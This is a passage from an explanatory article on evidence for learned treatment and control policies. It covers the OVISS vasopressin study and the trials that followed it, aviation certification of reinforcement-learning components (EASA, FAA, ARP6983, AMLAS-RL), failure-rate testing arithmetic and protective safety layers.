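*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), a later study by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), addressed the narrower question of when to add vasopressin. In septic shock, the most dangerous form of sepsis, doctors normally start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin as a second. The study trained a policy that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival with changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance in the blood that often rises in shock.

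They developed the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on 628 others from the same hospitals. For external validation, they used 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. The table compares the rule with the doctors' decisions in the external records. The values in the last four rows are medians.

| | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
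| Norepinephrine dose at the start (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the onset of shock | 5 | 4 |
| Organ failure score (0–24) | 9 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule scored higher than the doctors in weighted importance sampling. In a separate analysis, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when treatment in a given hour agreed with the rule (adjusted odds ratio 0.81, 95 percent confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). This ratio compares odds hour by hour and may not reflect cause and effect, so it does not mean that the rule would prevent 19 percent of deaths.

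Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole result. When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about √0.81 = 0.9, or 1.11 if turned upside down. The standard formula then gives

E = 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) ≈ 1.46

To explain the result fully, a confounder would have to be linked to both disagreement with the rule and death by a factor of about 1.46 each. A factor of 1.27 each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant. The records did not include the source of the infection or how long doctors took to control it, and either could plausibly have effects of this size.

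The result also depended on the researchers' choices. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps, gave all parts of the reward equal weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95. They found no link between agreement with the rule and dying in an odd- rather than even-numbered hour, which is some evidence against certain errors in the analysis. But the severity of a patient's illness doesn't affect whether death falls in an odd or even hour, so this check could not detect confounding by severity.

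*ABC'S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to interpreting AI studies, recommends caution because the benefit exceeds what randomized trials of vasopressin and similar drugs suggest. Those trials gave a combined relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). But the guide notes that some earlier studies support the idea that timing matters. Natalie Achamallah, a critical care doctor quoted in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

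### What the trials found

No published trial appears to have tested the OVISS rule itself, but the VASSPR trial tested earlier use of vasopressin in 3,959 adults with septic shock at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, hospitals switched between two strategies, starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine. Doctors could depart from the strategy for individual patients. Europa Press reported in *Sepsis* (2026) that survival and recovery over 28 days were similar under both strategies.

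The trial makes it less likely that starting earlier would by itself produce the benefit estimated in OVISS. It does not rule out a benefit from the learned rule, which also considers organ failure, lactate and the time since shock began. A fixed threshold might help some patients and harm others. Supporters of the rule now have to show that tailoring the timing to each patient produces the benefit.

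Evidence has not supported the AI Clinician's general preference for less fluid and more vasopressors either. According to the McMaster Optimal Aging Portal's summary of the ARISE FLUIDS trial, emergency patients with septic shock who received less fluid and earlier vasopressors did not spend more days alive and out of hospital. This trial also compared general strategies, not the learned policy.

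Hospital records can also show better survival under a different rule. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock*, de Nadal (2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 µg/kg/min. Mortality was 30.6 percent when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6 percent when they did not. The reported percentages imply that doctors started vasopressin too early in 19 of the 57 cases that broke the protocol and withheld it in the other 38. The study therefore does not show that starting early is harmful. Agreement with quite different rules can be associated with better survival, perhaps because doctors depart from any rule more often when a case is complicated.

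### From records to a supervised trial

Records are most informative about policies that differ only slightly from current practice. Suppose doctors choose an action half the time and a new policy chooses it 60 percent of the time. Over 20 steps, the largest possible weight is 1.2²⁰, or about 38, compared with about a million if the new policy always chose that action. By a standard measure, records from 1,000 patients would then be about as informative as data from 460 patients treated under the new policy. But such a small change usually brings only a small benefit. Gottesman and colleagues recommend limiting policies to treatments that doctors already give, reporting how many patients the estimate effectively depends on, and asking clinicians to check the recommendations.

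A policy that passes these checks is a reasonable candidate for a trial. Developers could first run it on live data without showing doctors its advice. This would reveal practical faults. For example, Komorowski and colleagues acknowledged that the AI Clinician used some laboratory values before doctors would have received them. This step would not show whether patients do better with the advice, so the trial has to randomly assign patients or hospitals to treatment with or without it, while doctors keep the final decision and monitor for harm.

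Hospital records are not enough evidence to let the policy set doses by itself. They contain little evidence about treatments that doctors rarely gave, and a favourable estimate of the policy's performance may come from confounding. The OVISS team plans to introduce its rule in hospitals before expanding nationally, according to HospiMedica's *AI Helps Optimize Therapy Selection and Dosing for Septic Shock*. Without a randomized comparison, the rollout would produce more records open to the same confounding.

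A randomized trial is feasible. A trial that randomizes individual patients needs about 3,000 patients to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 40 to 35 percent. VASSPR enrolled nearly 4,000 in about a year and a half as part of routine care, although a trial that randomizes whole hospitals generally needs more patients for the same precision.

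## Aviation certification and learned policies

Before a learned policy can control an aircraft in service, the manufacturer must convince an aviation authority that the aircraft is safe. The authority is the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in Europe and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. EASA's rules for AI were still a proposal in September 2026, and the proposal left out reinforcement learning.

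### Ordinary software and learned components

For ordinary aircraft software, engineers first work out what would happen if a function failed. The answer sets the function's development assurance level, or DAL, which runs from E (no effect on safety) to A (a failure could destroy the aircraft). Higher levels require more testing and more independent checks. The engineers then break the requirements down until a programmer can write code for each one, and record which requirement each part of the code serves.

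Nobody can trace a neural network in this way. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), a draft joint standard for machine learning in aviation, explains that people cannot directly understand a model's design or trace its details to the aircraft's requirements. For example, an engineer cannot point to the parameters of an ACAS Xu network that implement the rule about an intruder directly ahead.

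EASA's early guidance describes an alternative called "learning assurance", in which engineers examine the training data, the learning process and the resulting performance (Aviation Today, 2021). According to EASA, the main challenge is to guarantee that a model trained on samples will perform well on data it has not seen.

Reinforcement learning usually has no fixed data set to examine, because the simulator generates the data and the policy's own actions affect which situations come up. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, therefore apply four common requirements on data to the simulator and the training plan:

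- Accuracy: the simulator reproduces how the real machine and its surroundings behave.
- Completeness: it covers the whole environment in which the machine will operate.
- Relevance: the simulated inputs match those that the installed policy will receive.
- Balance: training explores widely and returns to situations that need more practice.

These requirements make sense only for a defined operating region. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) describes two such definitions as central to learning assurance, one for the operational domain and one for a separate operational design domain for the learned component. For a landing policy, these definitions might specify the runways, winds and aircraft weights. Evidence of generalization then means good performance in new situations within that region, and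 in the real aircraft as well as the simulator.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests that, before discussing a route to approval, an authority should ask the applicant to describe the system, including its intended function, operating limits, human role, data sources, validation evidence and plan for monitoring in service. It also suggests asking whether the evidence covers abnormal and extreme conditions, and warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

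### Which documents cover reinforcement learning

EASA's concept papers on machine learning cover reinforcement learning only in draft. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people (Level 1) or works together with them (Level 2). EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and accepted comments on it until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, where the system may operate with no person present. A policy that flew an aircraft under a pilot's supervision would probably be Level 2, and one that flew it alone would be Level 3.

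The rule proposal, NPA 2025-07, is narrower. EASA published it in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, and it sets general specifications for Levels 1 and 2. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that it covers supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers, and unsupervised learning, in which it finds patterns without them. EASA plans to add reinforcement learning later, probably because it proposed the rules seven months before releasing its draft guidance on the subject. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the comment period closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September. A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to individual areas of aviation.

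The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, ARP6983/ED-324, excludes reinforcement learning from its first issue. In the August 2025 draft, that issue covers only supervised learning models that stop learning before deployment, and only in functions up to DAL C. A failure at that level can reduce safety margins significantly but should not normally cause a crash. SAE and EUROCAE say these limits protect against the uncertainties of a new technology, and that a second issue will cover reinforcement learning.

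The committee was aiming for June 2026, but *AI-based Tooling* (2026), a set of ELISA workshop slides from that month, gave the end of the year as the planned date. EUROCAE lists a separate report on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, with a target date of 30 June 2027. Detailed requirements will probably take longer.

Starting with supervised learning also makes technical sense. The ACAS Xu networks learned to reproduce a table, so engineers can compare each output with the table's answer and set a limit on the error. A policy trained by trial and error has no such table of correct answers. Even for ACAS Xu, though, copying the table accurately would not have been enough, because the early networks could cause near-collisions over a whole encounter. The ACAS Xu networks appear to meet the standard's restriction on training methods, although the restriction to DAL C might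 still exclude them.

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, released in August 2024, separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed during operation, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. The FAA warns that adaptation can weaken a system's original safety, according to Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*. A policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen counts as learned AI, so the distinction neither excludes it nor sets requirements specific to it.

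One of the roadmap's principles is to use existing regulation as far as possible. Unmanned Airspace reported in 2024 that the FAA planned to be directly involved in AI projects because they are new and unusual, and to ask applicants to disclose their use of AI early. A manufacturer with a learned policy will therefore probably have to negotiate with the FAA over what evidence its particular aircraft needs.

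### A safety case for a small vehicle

A safety case is one way to organise such evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of ..." that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument breaks a broad safety claim into smaller ones until each is supported by evidence a reviewer can inspect, such as a test report.

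AMLAS was written for supervised learning, and Imrie and colleagues adapted it to reinforcement learning as AMLAS-RL. The method has six stages: setting the scope, writing requirements, planning the data, training, verifying and deploying. If a stage fails, the developers go back to an earlier one.

Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle in Safety-Gymnasium. It has to reach a goal before its energy runs out, limit its time in unsafe zones and avoid an obstacle. One requirement is that it collides on at most 10 percent of missions. The claim that it meets this requirement depends on several smaller claims:

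1. The limit is appropriate. Collisions matter because people who recover a damaged vehicle are at risk. Imrie and colleagues do not derive the figure of 10 percent.
2. The simulator is accurate. They assume that it represents the vehicle and its surroundings perfectly. For a real vehicle, this claim would need measurements.
3. Training covered the operating region. The training plan places every object at random in each episode, and a log records the training.
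4. The finished policy meets the limit. The developers test it first, and then a separate team follows its own test plan, which the developers have not seen.
5. The policy still meets the limit in the complete system. This requires further tests after installation.

The table shows the evidence for the fourth claim and the results for the other two requirements. The last three columns come from the separate team.

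| Requirement | Developers' tests | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Steps in unsafe zones, at most 20 | 15.9 | 15.5 | 23.5 | 17.5 |
| Collides, at most 10% | 7.6% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The policy passed the random tests but failed two requirements when it started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the developers should return to the planning stage. The developers could not have tailored the policy to these starting distances, because the separate team did not share its plan with them.

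The tests support the collision claim for missions that start at random positions but not for those that start close to the obstacle, even though the claim appears to hold in every column. With random starts, there were 27 collisions in 500 trials, which gives an upper limit of about 7.4 percent on the collision rate at 95 percent confidence. With starts near the obstacle, there were 19 in 250, which gives an upper limit of about 11 percent.

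The other two requirements have weaker support. A success rate of 60.8 percent in 500 trials is compatible with a true rate of 57 percent. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, but the table reports averages. Many missions can exceed the limit even when the average is below it, as happened in Safety Gym.

For the model checking, the team ran another 5,000 trials, grouped the results into a simplified model and calculated the probabilities with a verification tool. The model is built from the same simulator, so any error in the simulator carries over. The paper's formulas also swap the labels for reaching the goal and hitting the obstacle, so taken literally they require a collision on at least 60 percent of missions. This is probably a slip, since the reported results fit the intended requirements, but a reviewer of a real safety case would have to check it.

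Safety cases can also support claims about explainability. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* concerns an agent trained in a detailed simulation of the airspace managed by London's area control centre. Its assurance goal is that people can understand the agent's decisions, which is separate from whether the agent keeps aircraft apart.

### Three billion hours without a failure

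A collision on one mission in ten would be unthinkable for an airliner. For large passenger aircraft, the usual target for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is no more than one per billion flight hours. If failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of flying T hours without one is e^(−λT). To rule out a higher rate at 95 percent confidence, a tester needs

e^(−λT) ≤ 0.05, so T ≥ ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours

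This is the continuous-time version of the formula for the quadrotor's failure-free runs. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year would need 1,000 years to accumulate the required 3 billion hours. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours, and retraining the policy would restart the count.

Simulation is faster. Ten thousand processors, each running 100 times faster than real time, could simulate three billion hours in about four months. But the simulation would not reveal failures caused by a gust or sensor fault that it did not model. If such an event destroyed the aircraft once in a million hours, the real failure rate would be a thousand times the target.

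Aviation authorities accept a disciplined development process, with requirements traced to code, as a large part of the evidence that ordinary software is safe, rather than demanding three billion hours of testing. Much of that evidence is unavailable for a learned policy, and testing cannot realistically replace it.

### Reaching the target without the flight hours

Engineers can formally prove properties of a learned policy without flight testing, but current verification tools work mainly for small networks and simple models, such as those for the ACAS Xu collision avoidance system. A proof could therefore support only part of an airliner's safety case.

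When redundant controllers fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Suppose two such controllers each fail once in 100,000 hours, and the aircraft is lost only if both fail in the same hour. The probability of losing the aircraft is then 10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, a tenth of the target. Testing each controller to its required level takes only about 300,000 failure-free hours.

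The two controllers may not fail independently. If 1 percent of one controller's failures coincide with a failure of the other, both fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, a hundred times the target. Two policies trained in the same simulator could easily share a fault, and changing the type of network did not remove KataGo's weakness. Pairing a learned policy with a conventional controller is better, but both may still depend on the same sensor.

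The safety target is less strict when a policy's use is limited, for example to giving advice that a pilot is free to ignore or to flying a small drone over empty land. For a DAL C failure, the usual target is one per 100,000 hours, which takes about 300,000 failure-free hours to demonstrate. A hundred aircraft could fly that in a year. The limit in the joint standard therefore seems sensible, because it keeps learned components in uses where operating experience can still provide useful evidence. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, EASA's AI programme manager has described one early candidate, an AI-based system for detecting other aircraft, whose safety would continue to be assessed in service.

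The remaining option is a protective layer between the policy and the controls. It works like a shield or the X-62A's safety trips, but engineers build it from conventional software that an authority can certify by established methods.

### Whether the policy itself needs approval

Supporters of a protective layer can extend the reasoning behind the X-62A flights to certification, arguing that if the layer is reliable, an authority need not certify the policy and developers can retrain it without repeating the whole approval. EASA's conference paper contains a similar principle for AI tools that aviation organisations use on the ground: a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is harder in flight control, because the layer has to check each command within a fraction of a second, and rejecting a command is useful only if a safe alternative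 exists.

Opponents can point out that the policy determines how much work the layer has to do. Let r be the number of dangerous commands per hour and q the probability that the layer misses one. The target then requires

r × q ≤ 10⁻⁹

The layer can miss at most one dangerous command in a million if the policy issues one every 1,000 hours, but only one in a billion if the policy issues one every hour. If retraining made dangerous commands a hundred times more frequent, the accident rate would also rise a hundredfold, even though nobody had changed the certified software.

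Even a layer with a correct proof can miss something, so r still matters, because the proof depends on the sensors and the model of the aircraft. A policy that constantly pushes towards the limits exposes errors in the sensors or the model more often than one that stays well inside the limits. The pilot in the Guardrails flights exposed a model error this way.

The layer also enforces only its written limits, so a policy could respect a minimum altitude and still fly the aircraft until the fuel runs out. Engineers could add a fuel limit and others, but a layer that covers everything the policy could do wrong may become as hard to certify as the policy.

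EASA's draft guidance may allow a partial solution. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes an independent oversight system that would replace human monitoring in some Level 3 operations. According to the post, the AI itself is still subject to assurance, with more scrutiny for more critical uses.

The case for certifying only the safety layer is strongest for a drone that can always land or return safely, and whose layer has its own sensors and few hazards to cover. It is much weaker for an airliner close to the runway, where taking control away from the policy can itself be dangerous. Even for the drone, an authority would need evidence of how often the policy triggers the layer and whether the layer can handle those situations, and the developers would have to update that evidence each time they retrained the policy.
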